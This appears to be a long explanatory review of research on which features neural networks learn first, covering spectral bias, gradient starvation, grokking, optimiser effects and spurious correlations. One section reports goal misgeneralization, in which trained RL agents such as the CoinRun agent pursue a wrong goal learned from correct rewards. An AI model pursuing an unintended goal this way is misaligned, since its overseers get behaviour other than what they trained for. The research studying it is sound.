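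Chatterjee also sampled gradients for 600 of the network's weights to measure which images were responsible for the fall in loss. With 25% or 50% noise, the correctly labelled images contributed more at first, and the mislabelled images contributed more once the network had fitted the correctly labelled ones. This crossover did not occur with 75% noise. After adjusting for the sizes of the two groups, Chatterjee called the results "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". A later study of how gradient alignment changes during training, quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), found more evidence for a link between alignment and generalisation, but described the link as "complicated".

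*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a linear example to show the effect of weak gradient directions. Each training sample has a private input that is zero for every other sample, and in one of two datasets the samples also share a common input. Ordinary gradient descent can use the private inputs to memorise the samples. Updating with the median gradient across samples instead of the average prevents this, because only one sample contributes a gradient to each private input's weight, so the median is zero. The gap between training and test performance then disappears.

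Both papers try to explain why networks generalise well. A pattern that many samples support doesn't depend on any one of them, so it should also hold on new samples from the same source. But a spurious pattern can have just as much support. Photographs of bright dogs and dark cats produce gradients that agree very well, and so would new photographs with the same brightness cue.

### Evidence from deep networks

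Deep networks have no fixed eigenvectors because their internal representation changes as they learn. Researchers have instead looked at what a network can do at successive points in training. They used several measures of simplicity, which *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes as "inequivalent", so the results support several related claims rather than a single one.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) measured simplicity by frequency. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on 200 evenly spaced points from a curve made by adding ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, a tendency known as spectral bias. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one.

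That last result is compatible with the premise, even though a taller wave correlates more strongly with the target, because the researchers tracked the fraction of each wave that the network had fitted. In the linear model, this fraction depends only on the eigenvalue, not on the wave's final height. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a counterpart for very wide networks, where training splits into separate directions given by the network's kernel, and each direction's eigenvalue sets how fast it is learned. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows with the square of the frequency. By that rule, frequency 50 takes 100 times as long as frequency 5, and a tenfold difference in height wouldn't make up for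 it. High-frequency waves are less available to these networks, which makes their signal weaker.

Rahaman and colleagues found the same tendency on MNIST. They added a wave to the targets of a two-class digit task and tested the network against the clean targets. A slow wave worsened the best test result, but a fast wave of any height had little effect on it, because the network learned the digits before it began to fit the wave. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

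Another way to define simplicity is by what a simpler model could have achieved. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. Write $F$ for the network's prediction, $L$ for the linear classifier's and $Y$ for the label. Their measure is

$$\mu_Y(F; L) = I(F; Y) - I(F; Y \mid L).$$

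The first term is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives about the label to someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction. If the second term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

One task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had just become as accurate as the linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of its success. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained only 31%, so equal accuracy alone doesn't account for the overlap. The researchers then trained an 18-layer network on the same task and compared it with networks of two, four and six layers. Each shallower network explained the 18-layer network's progress for a while, and they stopped doing so one after another as training went on. When the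 18-layer network had just become as accurate as the six-layer network, the six-layer network explained 72% of its success, against 40% for a random classifier. The phases overlapped more for the four- and six-layer networks, and the researchers note that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

They also found that the network keeps what it learned from the simple classifier, even after it has fitted every training sample. That means it still does well on the samples that the simple classifier got right. This is compatible with the two-feature example, in which the coarse weight returns to zero, because the linear model still gets the 90% right by using the other feature.

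Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested more directly which pattern a network uses. The simplest statistics of an image class are the averages of its pixels, followed by the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and then relations among three or more pixels. An earlier paper, *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), trained networks on artificial data that matched the real data with growing precision. Belrose and colleagues instead trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones.

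In one test, they altered images of one class until their averages and covariances matched those of another. A network that relied on these statistics would classify an aeroplane altered to match birds as a bird. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would pick the new class 10% of the time, and a fully trained network should pick it less often because it still recognises the aeroplane. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network picked the new class for over 40% of such images. In another test, they generated images that kept only the simple statistics. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images whose pixels were each drawn independently than on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones.

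The result held for three network designs and two optimisers, and network size made little difference. Later in training, the networks relied less on the simple statistics, and their accuracy on the artificial images often fell below chance.

Belrose and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public training checkpoints. For text, the simplest statistic is how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs, and the next is how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs. The models' loss on random text with the same token frequencies as real text reached a low point first, followed by their loss on random text with the same pair frequencies. Both losses then rose for a time. They fell again later, probably because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

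*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that whole skills appear in quite a consistent order across models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models from different families and with different training data. The paper attributes this order to some skills being built out of others. That fits the idea of a leap, but a consistent order alone doesn't show that signal strength determines it.

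### Changing the order

The long period of wrong answers in the two-feature example comes from the units chosen for the coarse feature. Dividing that feature by three makes both features equally large without changing the labels, and the coarse feature is still wrong on 10% of samples. But the eigenvalues are now 1.8 and 0.2, and the output on the minority becomes $1 - e^{-0.2t}$, which is positive from the first step.

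A different optimiser can have a similar effect on the original data. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $\Sigma$, so every direction approaches its final value at the same rate. The coarse weight then stays at zero, and the fine weight follows $1 - e^{-t}$. To predict what a model will learn first, we therefore need to know the update its optimiser makes, because the raw gradient may be a poor guide.

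This matters for current language models because some, including DeepSeek-V4, were trained with an optimiser called Muon. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a sum of directions with different strengths and sets all the strengths to about 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version that learns all modes of a two-layer linear network at the same speed. Weak modes finish first because they have smaller values to reach, and a mode of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. Under ordinary gradient descent, the time is proportional to $1/s$, so strong modes finish first. A mode four times as strong as another takes about a quarter as long under gradient descent, but twice as long under simplified Muon.

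Learning time also depends on the model. Dragutinović and colleagues studied a simplified form of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different tokens. They calculated that the time to learn a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. The same simplified optimiser again learns all the components together, but finishes the stronger ones first.

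They then tested full Muon on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position indicated the label. To see which cue a network preferred, they moved the pixel to the position for a different label. Networks trained with SGD mostly classified these images by the digit, while those trained with Muon mostly used the pixel. If networks preferred the cue with the shortest description, those trained with SGD would have used the pixel too, because a rule about one pixel is far shorter than a description of a handwritten 7. But a single pixel of ordinary brightness is a small part of the image, so its signal is weak.

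The researchers measured the best accuracy that each network reached on plain digits during training. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when they made it brighter. Equalising the strengths of the patterns, as Muon does, protects the intended pattern when the spurious one is stronger, but helps the spurious one when it is weaker. Earlier researchers had argued that SGD's preference for simple solutions is a disadvantage when the data contain spurious features, but this experiment shows that it depends on how strong those features are.

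Learning everything at once can also make a network generalise worse. In another experiment, small transformers (the type of network used for language models) learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that the SGD network found a structure common to all the steps because it learned in sequence.

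The theory behind these results assumes that each update uses the full dataset. Jacobs and Burkholz show that small batches bring back some of the order. Muon in effect keeps the sign of each direction's gradient and discards its size. With a noisy gradient, the sign is sometimes wrong, and it is wrong more often when the true gradient is small. If the true gradient is a tenth of the typical noise, the sign is right about 54% of the time, and the average step is 8% of a full one. If the gradient is twice as large, the sign is right 58% of the time, and the average step is 16%. On average, then, the step is again roughly proportional to the gradient. For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, this gives

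$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{u}\,(s - u)$$

with time rescaled, so strong modes come first again. The predicted delays are milder than those in simulations, possibly because the theory assumes equal noise in all directions.

Jacobs and Burkholz's evidence from larger networks is less direct, because they measured effective rank (roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially) at the end of training, and final ranks don't show the order of learning. Smaller batches gave lower ranks in an image model trained on ImageNet, as one would expect if the strongest directions had come first. In a language model with 162 million parameters, however, quadrupling the batch size raised the total rank by only about 0.6%. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained their digit networks on batches, and the networks trained with Muon still relied on the pixel earlier than those trained with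 SGD, so batch noise doesn't always fully restore the order.

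## Whether the pattern learned first keeps the others out

In the two-feature example, the coarse feature was wrong on 10% of samples and eventually lost all its weight to the fine one. Suppose instead that it is never wrong. It equals $3y$ on every sample, the fine feature equals $y$, and either one is enough to predict the label. Let $m = 3\theta_{\text{coarse}} + \theta_{\text{fine}}$, so that the model's output is $my$ and $m = 1$ is a perfect fit. Gradient flow on squared error gives

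$$\frac{d\theta_{\text{coarse}}}{dt} = 3(1 - m), \qquad \frac{d\theta_{\text{fine}}}{dt} = 1 - m.$$

The coarse weight grows three times as fast as the fine weight throughout, and both stop growing when $m$ reaches 1. If they start at zero, the coarse weight reaches 0.3 and the fine weight reaches 0.1. The coarse feature then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the fine feature supplies 0.1. A feature three times as large ends up with nine times the influence, because its size makes its weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight in the output.

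In this example, the simplest case of Premise 3, more training changes nothing because no sample has any error left. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit the data just as well, but gradient flow starting from zero never reaches them. If the coarse feature is reversed at test time, the output becomes −0.8 times the label, so the model is wrong on every sample even though the fine feature still predicts the label perfectly.

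### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy loss, the error never reaches zero, so each sample keeps changing the weights at a rate proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$. Solving the equations for the same two features gives $m + e^m = 1 + 10t$. By $t = 10$, the rate has fallen to about a fiftieth of its starting value, and the fine weight has reached 0.46. Without the coarse feature, the fine weight would have reached 2.2. Both weights keep growing in a ratio of three to one, so the nine-to-one split in the output never changes.

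*Gradient Starvation* gives a formal definition. Let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training, and let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature leaves the network responding less to the other. The definition covers partial as well as complete starvation. In the squared-error example, a coarse feature of size $a$ leaves the fine weight at $1/(a^2 + 1)$, which is a half when $a = 1$ and a tenth when $a = 3$, but never zero. The paper's theorem also requires the two features to be coupled, roughly meaning that they occur in the same training examples. If every example carried only one of them, fitting one feature would leave the error on the other untouched.

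To illustrate the effect, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

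Their remedy is a penalty on large outputs, which limits the network's confidence. They tested it on telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while the digit's colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, although the researchers had used the test images to choose the settings. When the images showed only colour, both networks did equally badly, so the penalised network still used the colour cue. It had become less confident in that cue and had also learned shape.

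The penalty would not help in the example with $3y$ and $y$. Every sample there contains both features in the same proportion, so any loss that depends only on the output changes the two weights in that three-to-one ratio.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets to measure how completely a simple feature can displace others. Each sample in one dataset has 50 coordinates. In one coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, called slabs. Any one of the 50 coordinates alone can predict every label. Because the slabs are symmetric about zero, a slab coordinate, like a parity, has no correlation with the label and would give a linear model no signal.

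To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's value in each test sample with one drawn at random from the other samples. The new values look normal but carry no information about the label. If the network depends on that coordinate, its performance should fall sharply. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 1 if the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

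The same test on images used four standard image classifiers, trained on 50,000 examples. Each example was an image with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. The test on artificial data used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with the simplest randomised | AUC with the others randomised |
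|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 49 five-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest feature. Randomising all the others at once hardly changed their outputs, including their confidence. They could have learned the other features. Without the threshold coordinate, networks trained on the same number of samples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, and one of the image classifiers reached 95.4% on the cars and trucks alone. Adding more complex features, up to 249 of them, made no difference, and neither did changing the optimiser or the scale of the starting weights.

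Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The data have one threshold coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, but its weights on the slab coordinate have barely changed.

In the experiments, training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 passes through the data. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 99% confidence in the right answer, so little gradient was left by then. The networks might still have picked up other features with far more training, but Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They analysed two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, a few groups of neurons grow much faster than the rest,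 so a wide network behaves like a much smaller one. They showed that the bias towards simple features gets stronger late in training on data where no straight line separates the classes because the label depends on whether two inputs agree. The proof assumes that a network of four neurons converges in a particular way, which they checked by experiment. They also tested networks on pairs of digits and photographs, and the results supported their prediction that networks trained to a very small loss are harder to adapt to new tasks.

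The order of learning doesn't fully explain Shah and colleagues' result either. In another experiment, they took a network that already classified perfectly using slab coordinates and trained it on data in which a threshold coordinate replaced a slab it wasn't using. The network came to rely on the threshold too, even though it had learned the slabs first. When they mixed its starting weights with an equal or larger share of random weights, it ended up using only the threshold. They suggest that the network still had some training loss at the start, and that any remaining gradient would favour the threshold.

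### Features that a network has learned but doesn't use

A network can learn a feature even when another feature mostly determines its output. In the example with $3y$ and $y$, the weight on the fine feature is small but positive. Setting the coarse feature to zero at test time shrinks the model's output to a tenth of its usual size, but the output still has the right sign on every sample.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found something similar in image classifiers. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, but 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on images where the background always matched the bird still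 scored 94% on grey, though only 38.4% on the worst combination. A network trained entirely on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The network's output for a whole photograph was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, as in a linear model.

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. On the standard version of the bird dataset, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of training images showed blond men, it raised accuracy on the worst combination from 46.9% to 88.3%. To use this method, someone must know which correlation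 is spurious and collect examples that break it.

Much of the network's ability to recognise birds came from earlier training on ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet but never on the bird photographs reached 88.7% with a new last layer. One that started from random weights improved from 6.9% to only 53.9%, perhaps because the bird dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images. The portraits are better evidence that training on the spurious data can teach the intended feature, because networks trained on them from random weights still improved from 39.8% to 85.0%.

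Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights on the joined images. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the label, while the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. When the match was perfect, the network had 0% accuracy on the worst combination of top and bottom, which agrees with the result from Shah and colleagues.

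They then trained a new last layer to read the bottom half. This might succeed even if the network had learned nothing about the bottom half, because features useful for one kind of image often help with another, so they ran the same test on a network trained only on the top digits. That network scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on joined images with a perfect match reached 99% on 7s and 9s, but it did about the same as the digits-only network on clothes and vehicles, where there is no sign that training on the joined images had taught it the intended feature.

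However, the network learned the intended feature, even for cars and trucks, when the top half matched the label in only 99% of images. A new last layer could then classify the bottom half almost as well as if the network had trained on that half alone.

### Grokking

A network sometimes replaces a solution that already fits its training data. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could reach near-perfect accuracy on training examples while staying near chance on new ones, then become accurate on the new ones much later. They called this grokking. In one task, the network had to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where $a/b$ is the number that, when multiplied by $b$ and divided by 97, leaves remainder $a$. The network can memorise the answers in its training set or learn a rule that also gives the missing ones.

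Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, explain grokking by the speeds at which a network learns different patterns. In their model, the probability that pattern $i$ gets a training example right at time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (t - b_i)}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the pattern's ceiling, $\alpha_i$ is its speed and $b_i$ is the time at which it reaches half its ceiling. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does. Each pattern also has a number $g_i$ for how well it works on new examples. Grokking occurs if memorisation develops quickly with a low $g$ and the general rule develops slowly with a high one.

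In a repeat of the division experiment, the network soon learned an even faster pattern, that zero divided by anything is zero. This briefly raised its accuracy on new examples. Memorisation then pushed accuracy on the remaining new examples below chance, and the network learned the general rule only after that.

The difference in speed explains why the rule is learned late, but not why it replaces memorisation. Suppose both fit every training example, but memorisation gets every new example wrong ($g = 0$) and the rule gets every one right ($g = 1$). Davies and colleagues' model averages the two, which gives 50% accuracy on new examples. To reach 100%, they have to designate the rule as the "preferred" pattern, which then decides every example it can handle. Their model therefore assumes that the rule replaces memorisation.

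Weight decay might cause the replacement, because it keeps changing the weights after the loss gradient has nearly vanished. Power and colleagues found that it greatly speeds up grokking, and Davies and colleagues speculate that it does so by hindering memorisation. A table of memorised answers presumably needs more weight than a single rule. But a shortcut is also a single rule that covers many examples with little weight. In the example with $3y$ and $y$, weight decay shrinks both weights but leaves the nine-to-one split unchanged, since the coarse feature produces more output for the same weight. Grokking shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a rule after fitting its data, but this is weak evidence that it would replace a shortcut.

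### How exceptions and training time decide the outcome

A coarse pattern's errors can eventually push a model towards something better. When the coarse feature was wrong on 10% of samples, the linear model started to get those samples right at about $t = 1.6$. The same calculation gives $t = 16$ if the feature is wrong on 1% of samples and $t = 163$ if it is wrong on 0.1%. Cutting the exceptions tenfold makes the delay about ten times as long, and with no exceptions the delay is infinite, which is permanent lock-in. A training run that ends before the delay is over produces the same model as permanent lock-in would.

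Kirichenko and colleagues varied the number of exceptions in a task with coloured digits. They sorted the ten digits into five classes, gave each class a colour, and trained a small network for five passes through the data. The table shows the network's accuracy on the combination of class and colour where it did worst.

| Share of training images with the class's colour | Ordinary training | With a new last layer |
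|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When class and colour were not linked, the network reached 94.5%. As exceptions became rarer, the network stopped using the digits long before it stopped representing them. Some of the 77.3% may come from general-purpose image features, as was the case with the clothes and vehicles.

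A coarse pattern can also solve one part of a task without solving another. Du paired one handwritten digit with photographs of cars and cats, and another with trucks and dogs. The photograph determined the label, but the digit alone narrowed it down to two options. The network used the digit to choose the pair of options and the photograph to choose between them. When Du showed it a dog with the digit that had been paired with cars and cats, it answered "cat" 99% of the time. On test images that paired both digits with all four kinds of photograph, its accuracy was 49.24%, but it told vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time. The digit didn't distinguish vehicles from animals in training, so the network had to learn that distinction from the photographs.

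Training a new last layer raised the network's accuracy to only 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The first network had apparently lost, or never learned, some of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, since the digit had always been enough to tell them apart during training.

Exceptions to a simple pattern don't guarantee that a network learns the intended one, because it can memorise the exceptions instead. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the threshold coordinate was right only 95% of the time, while each of 49 seven-slab coordinates was always right. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks. Even with the best settings, the networks got 98% to nearly 100% of the training samples right but only about 95% of new ones. The networks relied on the threshold alone and had memorised most of its exceptions.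 Larger weight decay stopped the memorising, but accuracy on the training data then stayed at 95% too.

The cars and trucks had even fewer exceptions and turned out differently. This is probably because a slab coordinate gives gradient descent almost no signal at the start, so individual exceptions were easier to learn than the slabs. An intended pattern with a usable signal of its own can benefit from the leftover gradient.

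Whether a coarse pattern learned first keeps the others out depends on how much of the training signal it accounts for and how long training lasts. A pattern that fits nearly every sample leaves almost no gradient for learning anything else. One with more exceptions can still dominate if training stops early.

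## When a spurious pattern is learned instead of the intended one

A model can rely on a spurious pattern even when every label or reward it receives is correct. How long it does so depends on how often the pattern is wrong, how much harder the intended pattern is to learn, how much data there is, how large the model is and what it learned in earlier training. Marty and colleagues combine several of these factors in one formula.

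### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Their theory treats learning as data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender could transmit every label in full. If the labels follow a rule, it is cheaper to send the rule once, followed by whatever information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. For $N$ samples, the expected total in bits is

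$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $p$ is a model that gives each label a probability and $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe that model. If the labels are partly random, some of the second term is unavoidable. Subtracting that part leaves

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $D(p)$ is the excess data cost, the average number of extra bits per label that come from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities. Marty and colleagues' hypothesis is that a trained network behaves as if it had minimised this sum.

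Now compare a spurious pattern $s$ with an intended pattern $i$ that takes more bits to describe but predicts better. Setting $L_s + N D_s$ equal to $L_i + N D_i$ gives the dataset size at which they cost the same:

$$N^* = \frac{L_i - L_s}{D_s - D_i}.$$

If the intended pattern takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious one but saves 0.1 bit per sample, the savings offset the extra length after 10,000 samples. With less data, the spurious pattern gives the shorter total description.

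The saving per sample depends on how often the spurious pattern is wrong. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the intended pattern is always right, and it again takes 1,000 extra bits to describe. If the model's confidence in the spurious pattern matches that pattern's accuracy, the formula gives these crossovers:

| Spurious pattern is right on | Excess cost per sample | Samples needed |
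|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 2,100 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 12,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 87,700 |
| 100% | 0 bits | no amount is enough |

Each tenfold cut in the exceptions makes the crossover six or seven times as large. The same cut made the delay about ten times as long in the two-feature linear model, but that delay was training time on fixed data. Here $N$ is the number of distinct samples, and the theory assumes that training on them runs to completion.

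The last row has a counterpart in a theorem from *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) about a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent. In the theorem's setting, the correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, and a separate spurious feature correlates with the label directly. The spurious feature inevitably dominates when this correlation is as strong as possible.

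Using the formula requires measuring $L$. Marty and colleagues train networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label, and record the loss on new samples. The description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the loss starts at 1 bit per sample and falls in a straight line to zero over 2,000 samples, the area is 1,000 bits. As in Lovering and colleagues' measure, a pattern that the network learns quickly has a short description, so a parity rule counts as complex because the network learns it slowly.

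### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In the first version, the digit's shape always determined the label, while its colour, red or green, matched the label in 75% of images. Encoding the labels using colour alone takes about 0.81 bits per label.

They trained small networks from random starting weights on datasets of different sizes. To find out which feature a network used, they shuffled each feature among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The networks relied mainly on colour when trained on little data and mainly on shape when trained on more. The observed crossover was the dataset size at which shuffling the shapes began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colours did.

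The researchers then varied how reliable and how complex the features were. Making the colour less reliable made the crossover happen earlier, as the formula predicts, because each sample is then harder to explain by colour. Across all configurations, including those in a second version of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.976, and the predicted sizes were close to the observed ones.

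The agreement is strong, but the prediction requires a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers knew which features the network could use and could build datasets that isolated each one. They also measured the description lengths by training the same kind of network on those datasets. The formula predicts how features compete from how the network learns each one separately, but it can't identify the spurious patterns in an unfamiliar dataset.

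### When more data favours an unreliable pattern

In the second version of the task, more data eventually made the networks less reliable. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common sources. In one source, red marked images labelled 5 or more, and in the other it marked images labelled as smaller digits, so colour alone was useless. But the last column of pixels contained a watermark, drawn from a different set of 50 patterns for each source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source, interpret the colour and predict every label, including the flipped ones.

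Memorising the watermarks takes many bits, but relying on shape instead adds about 0.61 bits per label. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. Larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch. A network that depends on memorised watermarks cannot interpret the colour in images from a new source.

Three invented patterns show how this can happen. The coarse one takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess cost of 0.15 bits per sample. The intended one takes 1,100 bits and costs 0.05 per sample. The complex one takes 21,100 bits and has no excess cost. The total costs are:

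| Samples | Coarse spurious pattern | Intended pattern | Complex spurious pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,150 | 21,100 |
| 100,000 | 15,100 | 6,100 | 21,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 150,100 | 51,100 | 21,100 |

The intended pattern is favoured between 10,000 and 400,000 samples. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect the intended pattern. To do this deliberately, designers would need to know roughly where this range begins and ends.

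The theory compares models that each use a separate set of features, so it predicts a sudden switch from one set to another, but real networks switched gradually and used both features near the crossover. Marty and colleagues note that features in real tasks are often partly predictive, interact with each other and may be hard to separate. The tests used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and networks with two hidden layers, because estimating a description length means retraining a network from scratch many times.

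### The agent that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level when the coin was placed at random. Its reward was correct, but running to the right had earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made the wall at the end of the level passable to test what the agent had learned. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't aiming for the wall. But the critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different spurious patterns from the same correct reward.

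An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate above one half is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to seek the coin.

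In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. If an agent that always runs right still collects 59% of randomly placed coins, it would miss the coin in only about 0.8% of training levels. The exceptions also don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

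But 2% is not a general threshold. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, it kept heading for the corner unless they scattered the cheese over quite a large area around that corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used three grid mazes and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In two of the mazes, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough for them to learn the right goal. Much longer training helped only slightly in that maze.

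Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show why rare exceptions may have little effect. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then falls short of the best possible average score by at most $\alpha$. If training stops within $\alpha$ of the best average, it may have produced that agent. This shows that training could produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not that training will favour that goal.

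Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable one. In the maze with cheese in the corner, this worked when 1% of levels put the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But the method needs a good estimate of the best achievable score. In a maze with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

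When no training level distinguishes two patterns, which one the agent follows depends on which its network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour rather than shape. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that colour was easier than shape to decode from untrained image networks.

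### Larger models can memorise the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a larger model can do worse than a smaller one, even though it can learn more complex patterns. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where blond men are rare. To compensate, they weighted the images so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in the loss.

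The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in the combination where it did worst. Wider networks made fewer errors on average, but their error on the worst combination rose above 60%, even though they classified every training image correctly. A narrow network can't memorise all the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to find a rule that works for them too. A wide one can use the spurious pattern for most images and memorise the rest.

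A simulation from the same study shows why a model might rely on the spurious attribute and memorise the exceptions. The spurious attribute matched the label on 90% of the 3,000 training samples, which left about 300 exceptions to memorise. The intended feature was so noisy that even the best rule based on it alone got about 16% of samples wrong, or roughly 480, so relying on the spurious attribute required less memorising. Large models had an error of about 55% on the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were equally common, large models did better than small ones.

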